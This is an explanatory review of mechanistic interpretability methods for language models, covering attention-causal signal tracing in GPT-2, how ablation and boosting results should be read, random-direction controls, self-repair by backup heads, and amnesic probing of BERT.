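Directions taken from the same decomposition are a stricter control than six arbitrary directions in the residual stream, because the head can respond to them. On average, only about a twelfth of an arbitrary direction's squared length lies in the 64 dimensions that can affect the head's queries, so an arbitrary direction could fail to have an effect simply because the head cannot read most of it.

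The random edit is not matched in length to the signal edit. It is probably shorter, because the trace selects heads that write strongly along the signal directions. But it could also be longer, because Franco and Crovella describe the random vector as a projection of "the residual", which taken literally includes what every component wrote along those directions, not just the output of one head. Either way, a difference in effect between the two edits could come from their directions, their lengths, or both.

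Another problem is that the random directions come from terms the rule had already classified as noise. In the example with eight terms, the noise sums to −1. Removing two of its six terms at random takes away −1/3 on average, which raises the score from 17 to 17.33. Removing the two signal terms lowers the score by 18. This gap is not new evidence about the head, because the rule had already sorted the terms by their effect on the score.

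The calculation is exact only when the edit removes everything along the chosen directions. A noise term can be small because large contributions from two earlier heads cancel, and removing only one head's contribution would then change the score considerably. So the control's design makes a small random effect on the attention score more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

The direct form of this objection doesn't apply to the logit difference, because Franco and Crovella chose the signal terms from attention scores alone, without using the right answer or the model's output. A signal could fully account for a head's attention and still have no effect on whether the model outputs "Mary".

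Local edits still have some of this problem. A local edit at the last token acts mainly by changing where the reading head attends. If a random edit barely changes that head's attention, it is unlikely to change the answer, and the comparison mostly shows that the head's attention matters. Global random edits are a broader test because the altered vector also reaches MLP layers and other heads, for which the directions may not be noise.

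The control also keeps the earlier head the same and randomises only the directions. It can therefore support the claim that a head's influence lies in a particular subspace, but not that the trace identified the right heads. For evidence of the latter, the study relies on the heads' overlap with the known circuit and on whether edges with larger estimated contributions have larger effects.

### What the edits did

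Ablation lowered the logit difference for almost all of the tested edges, and boosting generally raised it. Edges with larger estimated contributions usually had larger effects. For example, this held for edges into head (10, 0) at the last token under both global and local edits. Franco and Crovella concluded that their method generally finds communication paths that GPT-2 uses for this task.

The pattern across edges is better evidence than any single bar in Franco and Crovella's charts, because contributions estimated from the unedited model correctly predicted which edits would matter more. The comparison with random edits is less precise, because they charted it edge by edge and gave no overall figure for how far the effects of the signal edits exceeded those of the random ones.

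Sometimes a local edit had a larger effect than the global edit on the same edge. Franco and Crovella suggest that other components modified the signal before it reached the reading head, which can weaken a change made at the source. In other cases the global edit had a larger effect, presumably because several later heads used the same signal.

They also ablated groups of edges. If two edges lie on parallel paths and each ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.3, removing both should lower it by about 0.6. If the edges lie on the same path, removing the first already interrupts the signal the second would have carried, so removing both may lower the logit difference by little more than 0.3.

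The results often followed this logic. Heads (0, 11) and (0, 9) send signals forward along parallel paths. Globally ablating all the outgoing edges of either head had a significant effect, and ablating both sets together had a larger, roughly additive one. Effects on parallel paths were also additive in many of the other cases, while effects on serial paths frequently were not. Random directions offer no comparable check, because the prediction comes from the layout of the graph. The additivity check is still loose, since "many" and "frequently" allow exceptions.

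Local ablation of the edges from heads (0, 11) and (0, 9) had a smaller effect than global ablation. Franco and Crovella take this as a sign that the model has redundant paths for the task, such as the backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues described.

### How small were the edits?

Franco and Crovella compared the activation before and after each low-dimensional local edit to see how far it had moved, and found a cosine similarity generally above 0.999. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

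A cosine of 0.999 sounds closer to no change than it is. If the edit leaves the length of a vector unchanged, the distance it moves, as a fraction of that length, is

√(2 × (1 − 0.999)) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045

An edit can therefore displace the activation by about 4.5% of its length without the cosine falling below 0.999. At a cosine of 0.99, the displacement would be about 14%. Franco and Crovella report that the activation's length typically changes by less than 1%, but this doesn't rule out a displacement of this size, because a vector can turn without changing length.

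A displacement of 4.5% can be large compared with one attention head's output. If a head's output were perpendicular to the rest of the activation and 4% as long, removing the output entirely would still leave a cosine of 0.9992. The reading head is also unusually sensitive to this displacement, which lies along the directions that produced that head's attention score. So although the high cosine is a good reason to think that the edited activations resembled normal ones, it doesn't make the change in the answer surprising.

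### The exception: head (9, 6)

Head (9, 6) is a name mover head, so weakening the signals that direct its attention should make the model worse at the task. Ablating those signals globally did lower the logit difference. But when Franco and Crovella ablated them locally, so that only (9, 6) received the altered input, the logit difference rose, and boosting them locally lowered it. This reversal appeared for every edge into (9, 6) that they edited locally.

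Local ablation reduced the attention score from head (9, 6) to the name, as intended. Unexpectedly, this lower attention somehow helped the model choose the right name, and the logit difference rose in proportion to the reduction.

A plausible reason for the difference between the global and local results is that the earlier heads' signals also reach other name mover heads, such as (9, 9) and (10, 0). A global ablation weakens them all, and the harm from weakening the others may outweigh any benefit from weakening (9, 6). A local ablation weakens only (9, 6), so it produces the benefit without that harm.

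The reason for the benefit is less clear. Head (9, 6) may add something to the residual stream that favours the wrong name on these prompts, or later components may overcompensate for its weaker output, a form of self-repair. Franco and Crovella say only that the head seems to have a different role from the other name movers and needs further study.

The attention scores show that the trace found a signal that head (9, 6) uses, even though using it more made the answer worse. Taken alone, the global edits would make (9, 6) look like an ordinary name mover, and the local logit differences might suggest that the trace had found the wrong signal.

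### From the raw score to relative attention

Removing everything the 2024 rule counts as signal might still leave a head attending to the same token, a weakness separate from the rule's controls. The removal leaves that token with a score of zero or less, but softmax depends on how the score compares with the others. If a head chooses among four tokens and the other three have scores of −5 after the usual division by 8, a token with a score of zero still gets 98% of the attention.

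In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for features with a provable causal relationship to the attention pattern. As described in their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they take a head that attends from one token to another and look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

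They replace the raw score with relative attention, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens available to the head:

relative attention = score(d, s) − (1 / (d − 1)) × Σ_{j ≠ s} score(d, j)

Here s is the source token and d is the position of the destination token. Positions are counted from one, so d is also the number of tokens the head can attend to. Unlike softmax, this quantity is linear, so it splits exactly into contributions from singular vectors and from earlier components.

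Relative attention must also be positive for any token whose real attention weight is above 1/d. A weight above 1/d means that the exponential of the token's score exceeds the average of all the exponentials. That average is at least as large as the exponential of the average score, because the exponential function curves upwards. The token's score is therefore above the average score, and so above the average of the other tokens' scores.

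If an edit brings a token's relative attention down to zero or below, its weight cannot exceed 1/d, the weight it would get if the head divided its attention equally among d tokens. Suppose four tokens have scores of 5, 1, 2 and 0 after division by 8. The first token's relative attention is its score minus the mean of the other three, 5 − 1 = 4, and its weight is 0.93. Lowering its score by 4 reduces its relative attention to zero and its weight to 0.20, which is below 1/4.

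Franco and Crovella choose the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the whole relative attention. This is closely related to the earlier rule, because once the chosen terms reach the total, the rest must sum to zero or less. They then choose the smallest set of earlier components whose contributions within that subspace reach the total. The main difference is that removing these contributions has a guaranteed effect on attention.

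The guarantee does not cover the model's answer, as head (9, 6) had already shown, so Franco and Crovella still had to intervene on the signals and test the output. They report that these interventions affected task performance even though the activations kept a very high cosine similarity to the originals. The circuits, each traced from a single run of the model, performed about as well as previously published ones.

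The method also explained some of the attention that the 2024 study had set aside, namely the weight that idle heads place on the first token, known as an attention sink. Franco and Crovella found "control signals" responsible for these sinks. On the Mary and John task, the signals were in the source token for GPT-2 and in the destination token for Gemma-2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. The full study describes "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads".

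### ACC++ and smaller signals

Relative attention is a safe substitute for the attention weight, but using it can mean removing more than necessary. In the example above, the first token's weight falls to 1/4 once its score has dropped by about 3.7, so the full drop of 4 isn't needed. Requiring the full drop may include extra directions and components that contribute little.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work directly with the attention weight. Their method, ACC++, refines attention-causal communication (ACC). It splits the contribution of every earlier component, now including MLP layers and the initial token encoding, along each of the reading head's singular vectors. Each pairing of a component with a singular vector is a candidate signal. ACC++ scores each candidate by its effect on the attention weight,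 then removes the highest-scoring candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

The scores come from integrated gradients, a technique that adds up a quantity's sensitivity to each input along a path from zero to the input's actual value. If C_ij is candidate i's contribution to the attention score of token j, the candidate's score is

IG_i = ∫ p_s(t) × (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

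where p(t) is the set of attention weights the head would have if all its attention scores were multiplied by t. The part in brackets compares what the candidate adds to token s with what it adds to the tokens on average, weighted by their attention. A candidate that raises every token's score by the same amount gets zero, as it should, because softmax ignores such a change. The method computes these scores once. When Franco and colleagues recomputed them after every removal, they got poorer circuits.

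They set the threshold at 2.5/d, where the distribution of attention weights changes from many nearly equal weights to a few unusually large ones. In the example with four tokens, the threshold is 2.5/4 = 0.625, and the first token's weight falls to that level when the token's score drops by about 2.1.

Franco and colleagues repeated the 2025 experiments with the new method in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Besides the Mary and John task, they used tasks that require a pronoun of the right gender or a number greater than the one in the prompt. Most signals now occupied a single direction. The graphs had fewer nodes and edges, but the circuits performed about as well as before. Part of this reduction may come from the threshold, since 2.5/d is easier to reach than the 1/d that relative attention guarantees. Single-direction signals are still clearly better for interventions, because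 the edit contains less irrelevant content.

In the four-way test on the Mary and John task, ablating or boosting ACC++ signals changed performance substantially in all three models, while ablating or boosting random signals had much weaker effects. The residual stream's cosine similarity and length ratio before and after the edit were both close to 1, so Franco and colleagues conclude that large, unnatural changes to the residual stream did not cause the effects.

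This extends the 2024 result to two more models and to much smaller signals. It doesn't settle the question about length, because the signal and random edits could still have differed in size even though all of them were small. The output test covers only one of the three tasks. For the other two tasks, pronouns and numbers, the evidence concerns attention and the performance of whole circuits.

### One task, several mechanisms

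The same study gives a reason to be careful with averages over prompts. Franco and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, balanced across 15 wordings and the two possible orders of the names, and traced a separate graph for each prompt that a model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the graphs fell into two clear groups according to whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither name order nor wording separated them well.

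In GPT-2, head (9, 9) attends to the right name in both groups of examples, but it uses different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head (8, 6) writes the matching feature to the last token, and the match leads (9, 9) to attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, the heads mark it with more general information about position and sentence structure. The combined signals entering (9, 9) in representative examples of the two groups had a negative cosine similarity.

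A language model wrote the description of each signal after reading 40 passages in which that signal was strong. A second step tested whether the description fit such passages better than randomly chosen text. Descriptions passed this test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The account of "Kelly" is therefore plausible, but the evidence that the two groups use different signals is stronger than the evidence for the descriptions of those signals.

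The 2024 prompts also contained both orders of the names. Franco and Crovella chose the signal directions separately for each prompt, so their edits could change with the mechanism. A fixed steering vector taken from prompts with one order of names could not adapt this way, and might even push head (9, 9) the wrong way on prompts with the other order. The average effect over all 256 prompts still combines the two mechanisms, so an edge that matters a lot for one order and very little for the other would look moderately important for both.

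## What do ablation and boosting each show, and what if they disagree?

In GPT-2 small, ablating a signal usually lowered the logit difference and boosting it usually raised it. The two edits can disagree because they test different claims. Ablation gives evidence about whether a signal is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, while boosting gives evidence about whether supplying the signal is sufficient to produce the behaviour. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests necessity only on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context.

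### Redundant paths

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each copy the right name to the end of a sentence. The table shows the logit difference under three simple ways of combining them.

| Heads working | Either head is enough (OR) | The model requires both (AND) | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only one | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating head A causes no drop in the OR case, a drop of 3 in the AND case and a drop of 1.5 in the additive case. A researcher who ablates the heads one at a time in the OR case will conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour.

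*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this test with its reverse, which it calls denoising. The researcher runs the model on an altered prompt that no longer produces the original answer, then restores one component's value from the original prompt. Restoring A while B is still missing adds 3 in the OR case, nothing in the AND case and 1.5 in the additive case. Restoration therefore detects redundant heads, which removal misses, but it misses heads that depend on a partner. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result for circuits built from these three kinds of gate.

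Boosting is a weaker test of sufficiency than denoising, because it adds the signal to a run in which everything else already works. If boosting raises the logit difference, more of the signal produces more of the behaviour while the rest of the model is in its usual state, but the signal might still do nothing without another signal. Boosting can also have no effect when the signal is sufficient. In the OR case, the output is already 3, and strengthening A may not raise it.

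Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the effects of removal and restoration differ in real models. They call the removal effect minus the restoration effect an interaction, which in the table is −3 for OR, +3 for AND and zero for the additive case. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task by each effect. When the altered prompts only swapped the names, the two rankings correlated at 0.919. With prompts that differed more from the originals, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Whether one head appears to matter more than another can therefore depend on the test used.

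A small set of components can also be necessary for a behaviour but far from sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models, including GPT-2, distinguish living from non-living things. Replacing the values on 20 highly ranked connections reduced faithfulness, a measure of how much of the behaviour survives, to below 0.1 in every model. But the sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour were often large and spread through the network.

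### The directional part and the common part

Three runs of the model give three results: F₀ without an edit, F₋ with the signal ablated and F₊ with the signal boosted. From these a researcher can calculate two quantities:

directional part = (F₊ − F₋) / 2

common part = (F₊ + F₋) / 2 − F₀

The effects of boosting and ablation each have two parts: a common part, which is the same for both edits, and a directional part, which reverses when the edit reverses. The effect of boosting, F₊ − F₀, is the common part plus the directional part, and the effect of ablation, F₋ − F₀, is the common part minus the directional part.

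To see why the split is useful, let t be the amount of signal added, so that t is −1 for ablation, 0 for no edit and 1 for boosting. If the response is smooth,

F(t) = F₀ + gt + ½ht² + …

where g is the slope and h is the curvature. Odd powers of t change sign when t does, so they cancel in the common part. Even powers keep their sign, so they cancel in the directional part. If the higher powers are small, the directional part is g and the common part is h/2. On a straight line the common part is zero.

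If a prompt has a logit difference of 3.5, which ablation lowers to 2.9 and boosting raises to 3.9, the directional part of the effect is (3.9 − 2.9)/2 = 0.5 and the common part is (3.9 + 2.9)/2 − 3.5 = −0.1. If subtracting and adding a random vector of the same length both give 3.4, the random edits have a directional part of zero and a common part of −0.1. General disturbance could therefore explain all of the common part of the signal's effect but none of the directional part. Someone who ran only the ablation would report an effect of −0.6 and could attribute too much of it to the signal.

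### What each pattern suggests

The numbers below are invented changes in the logit difference.

| Pattern | Ablation | Boosting | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects, as expected | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Only ablation works | −0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Only boosting works | 0 | +0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Both hurt | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both move it the wrong way | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

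Ablating and boosting should have **opposite effects** if later components read the signal and respond roughly in proportion to it. General damage is a poor explanation for this pattern, since damage should not help when the edit changes sign. But the edited direction may only overlap with the one the model uses, in which case both edits still work, but more weakly. The direction might also affect the output directly, raising the score for "Mary" without going through the head that supposedly reads it, which a local edit can test.

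**If only ablation works**, the signal may already be having nearly its full effect. A head that gives 83% of its attention to the right token can lose 83 percentage points but gain only 17. Boosting on prompts where the model is less certain leaves more room for improvement. Boosting may also fail because the behavior needs a second signal as well (an AND arrangement), and that signal is the limiting factor. Finally, the replacement value used in the ablation may have caused the damage, which repeating the test with a different value helps check.

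**If only boosting has an effect**, a backup may be compensating when the signal is removed, or the signal may be too weak to matter at its normal strength. Suppose a later neuron responds only when the signal exceeds 1.5, and the signal's usual strength is 1. Removing the signal changes nothing, but doubling it activates the neuron, which doesn't happen in normal runs. Removing the suspected backups along with the signal can distinguish the two explanations. If the signal is below the threshold, removing it should still have no effect.

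**When both edits hurt**, the usual suspicion is general disturbance, in which case random edits of the same size should do similar harm. Both edits can also hurt because the signal works best at a particular strength. If later layers use the signal's strength as a quantity, removing the signal and doubling it both give them the wrong value. The directional part is then close to zero even though the model relies on the signal. Averaging over prompts can produce the same pattern when the signal helps on half of them and harms on the other half, so it is safer to calculate the directional part for each prompt before averaging.

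**When both edits move the behaviour the wrong way**, as local edits into head (9, 6) did, the signal affects the output but works against the measured answer. This happens either because the component suppresses that answer or because later components overcompensate for the edit.

Ablation and boosting may also both have no effect. This would happen if the model doesn't use the signal, but it would also happen with head A in the OR case.

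### Curvature and ceilings

A ceiling can produce a large common part without any disturbance. Suppose that a later component adds twice the signal's strength to the logit difference, up to a maximum of 2.2. At the usual strength of 1 it adds 2. Ablation reduces this to 0, and boosting raises it only to 2.2:

directional part = (2.2 − 0) / 2 = 1.1

common part = (2.2 + 0) / 2 − 2 = −0.9

The signal only helps, yet the common part looks like harm from editing, and the directional part is barely half the true slope of 2. Smaller edits avoid this problem. Changing the signal's strength by a tenth in each direction gives 1.8 and 2.2, so the directional part is 0.2, or 2 per unit of signal, and the common part is zero. On a smooth curve, the directional part shrinks in proportion to the edit's size, while the common part shrinks with the square of the edit's size. A common part that persists under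 small edits therefore needs another explanation.

The choice of measure can also add a ceiling. Suppose ablation lowers a logit difference from 3 to 2 and boosting raises it to 4. The directional part is 1 and the common part is zero. If the model is choosing only between two names, the probability of the right name is 0.953 at baseline, 0.881 after ablation and 0.982 after boosting. Ablation lowers the probability by 0.072 and boosting raises it by only 0.029, which gives a common part of −0.021. The problem is worse with accuracy, because GPT-2 small already gets 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts right, so boosting could raise that figure by at most 0.7 percentage points.

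In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured part of such a response curve in four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' signal on a scale where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between.

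At each dose, they measured how much other directions later in the model contributed to the verdict. Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably, and their responses were close to straight lines between +1 and −1. Lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the two half doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The responses levelled off beyond −1.

Zero ablation can fall well outside this range. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement then gives a dose of −2, which takes it further from normal than the false statement does. Doubling the activation to 6 gives a dose of +4. Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above +1, so their straight lines are not evidence about boosting.

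### Why removal understates importance

A component's direct effect is what its output adds straight to the answer's logit, with every other component held at its usual output. Its total effect, which ablation measures, also includes the changes that later components make in response. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect because these later changes make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ablation also removes input that later components use, which could make the total effect larger.

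McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. They tested a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output at a time, at the last token, with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

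In Chinchilla, removing an attention layer with a large direct effect often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cannot be the general cause of this compensation, because Chinchilla was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause of GPT-2's backup heads.

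If a layer adds 1 to the answer's logit and later layers restore 0.7 when it is ablated, ablation shows an effect of only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that 0.3 is usually still visible, so self-repair is a bigger problem for measuring a layer's importance than for detecting it.

Individual results vary a lot around the averages. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for each of the smaller models. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

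Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relationship to the result of ablating the head. Rescaling by layer normalisation restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as only a rough guide. A few neurons in the last MLP layer produced much of the remaining self-repair, though the neurons involved varied between prompts.

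In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to the Mary and John task. Removing all three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

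They used this to find backups. They ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the score was only 0.40. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to damage in general.

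### Does anything really switch on?

Later components can restore an output without taking over a lost function. Suppose one head adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation of self-repair. Of the 68 directions that responded in their experiment, 52 were "counterweights", which pushed against the verdict more strongly as the main neurons' signal grew. One Gemma neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened the signal and then reversed it. The neuron pushes against whichever verdict the signal points to, so reversing the signal makes it push toward the original verdict. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads the intervention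 could reach followed the same straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Gong and colleagues' results partly fit this account. The backup heads were already contributing 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more name movers were removed, so they seem to respond gradually rather than switch on. The proposal is still too broad for the evidence. Apart from the check on GPT-2, it rests on one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions because those directions promoted or suppressed words related to truth.

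*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, the contribution of backup heads grew and the opposition from copy-suppression heads fell almost to zero. Blocking only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so something else that the full removal changed must have triggered it.

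### Boosts can shrink too

A counterweight that responds in proportion also cancels part of a boost. In the example above, doubling the head's output adds 1 to the logit directly, but the neuron now subtracts 1.4 instead of 0.7. The logit rises by 0.3, as much as ablation lowers it. The directional part is 0.3 and the common part is zero, so the two edits agree, but both understate the head's direct effect of 1.

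If a backup acts only when the head is missing, ablation still lowers the logit by 0.3, but boosting raises it by the full 1. The directional part is then 0.65 and the common part is +0.35. A positive common part is therefore a reason to look for backups, although it would also appear if the response got steeper as the signal grew.

Rushing and Nanda observed a similar effect within single heads. When they added a head's output back to the residual stream that the same head reads, some heads wrote less and others wrote more. One "self-repressing" head in GPT-2 medium reduced its direct effect in proportion to how much of its own output they added. A boost made upstream of a self-repressing head can therefore seem weak because the head reduces its own contribution.

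In many newer models, the next layer cancels part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been edited. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest this helps explain why steering often requires extreme amplification.

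The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so the boosting results there may not carry over to models that correct themselves in this way. It also varies by signal. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer cancels some subspaces of the previous layer's output and reinforces others, so two boosts of the same size can have very different effects for reasons unrelated to how much the model uses each signal.

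### Components that make the answer worse

Removing a component can improve performance. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) searched for attention heads whose removal has this effect in four Llama 3 models of one to eight billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusted all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed. The tasks covered mathematics, common sense and syntax.

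A head that doesn't affect the task could end up with any gate value, so Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice more from the same starting point. One fit included a slight push towards 1 and the other a slight push towards 0. Their classification depends on how each head's gate responds:

| Type of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
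| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

Removing heads in order of their scores changed the probability of the correct text as expected. Removing facilitating heads lowered it, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none of them were left. This check is partly circular, because the fitting had already favoured low gates for heads whose output made the correct text less likely.

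More surprisingly, heads rarely kept the same role when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. Depending on the model and task, 14% to 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but at most 1.3% did so in all ten. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A head may interfere when one set of heads performs the task but be useful when another set does, so a finding that removing it helps also depends on the other heads. Similarly, ablating a name mover has a different effect once its backups are gone.

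Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence on a larger scale in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit did. Once the circuit was ablated, ablating the other 118 heads as well moved the result back towards the right name.

An improvement after removal doesn't prove that the component is a flaw. A head that lowers the score of the most likely word hurts performance only when that word is right, and the Mary and John task contains only prompts with a clear right answer. The improvement may not even depend on the information the component carries. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M could raise the right token's logit even when the head's direct effect on that logit was positive. No attention or MLP layer comes after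 the head in that model, so the rise could only come from normalisation.

Boosting can help tell these cases apart. If a head's content works against the answer, boosting it should make the answer worse, giving a negative directional part. If removal helps for some other reason, boosting may do nothing or even help. Causal head gating caps its gates at 1, so it finds heads whose removal helps but doesn't test what happens when they are boosted.

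## Why compare with random directions at all?

A large enough change to almost any activation will alter a model's output. If accuracy falls after a researcher removes a signal, the model may have depended on that signal, or any change of that size may lower accuracy. Comparing ablation with boosting helps distinguish these explanations, but many studies do only one of the two.

The second explanation, the generic-disturbance hypothesis, is that the effect comes from the size of the edit rather than its direction. If this is right, an edit of the same size in a random direction should change the behaviour about as much. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this for a direction that makes models decline to answer. To make each random direction, it draws every entry of a vector from a normal distribution and scales the vector to length one. The cosine similarity between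 such a vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. For Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, that is 0.02, so the random edit contains almost none of the signal. In a single run, increasing the strength of the random directions produced no clear systematic change in abstention.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made early use of this control in *Amnesic Probing*. They tested whether BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the grammatical information that probes can decode from it. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words.

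They removed a property using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then projects out the directions the classifier relied on. It repeats this with a new classifier on what remains, until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues projected out the same number of random directions. If removing them does less damage than INLP, they conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for the task. If the damage is similar or greater, they conclude that there is no evidence the model uses the property, which is weaker than evidence that the model doesn't use it.

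They edited BERT's final 768-dimensional vector for each word, just before the layer that predicts the word. Without an edit, accuracy was about 94%, because in this version of the task BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (e.g. subject) | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
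| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. Removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82 points, so only about five points of the drop depended on which directions INLP chose. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by only 32 points, but this is better evidence, because random removal accounts for less than five of those points.

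A probe could decode phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, but removing them lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy no more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had finished using this information in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly more, by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal.

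The control also helps interpret results for individual groups of words. With the target words hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while removing random directions left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell by 8.7 points, but removing random directions also lowered it by 4.0 points, so general disturbance could explain almost half of that loss.

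### When random removal did more damage

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and compared INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions.

Mean projection calculates the average activation for each class, such as nouns, and subtracts the average for all the other classes. This gives one direction per class, and the method projects them all out in one step. LEACE also takes one step, but it provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property from the edited activations.

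| Method | Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing the property | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Grammatical relation | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| INLP | Part of speech, 45 types | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| INLP | Part of speech, 12 types | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | Grammatical relation | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| Mean projection | Part of speech, 45 types | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
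| Mean projection | Part of speech, 12 types | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | Grammatical relation | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| LEACE | Part of speech, 45 types | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| LEACE | Part of speech, 12 types | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

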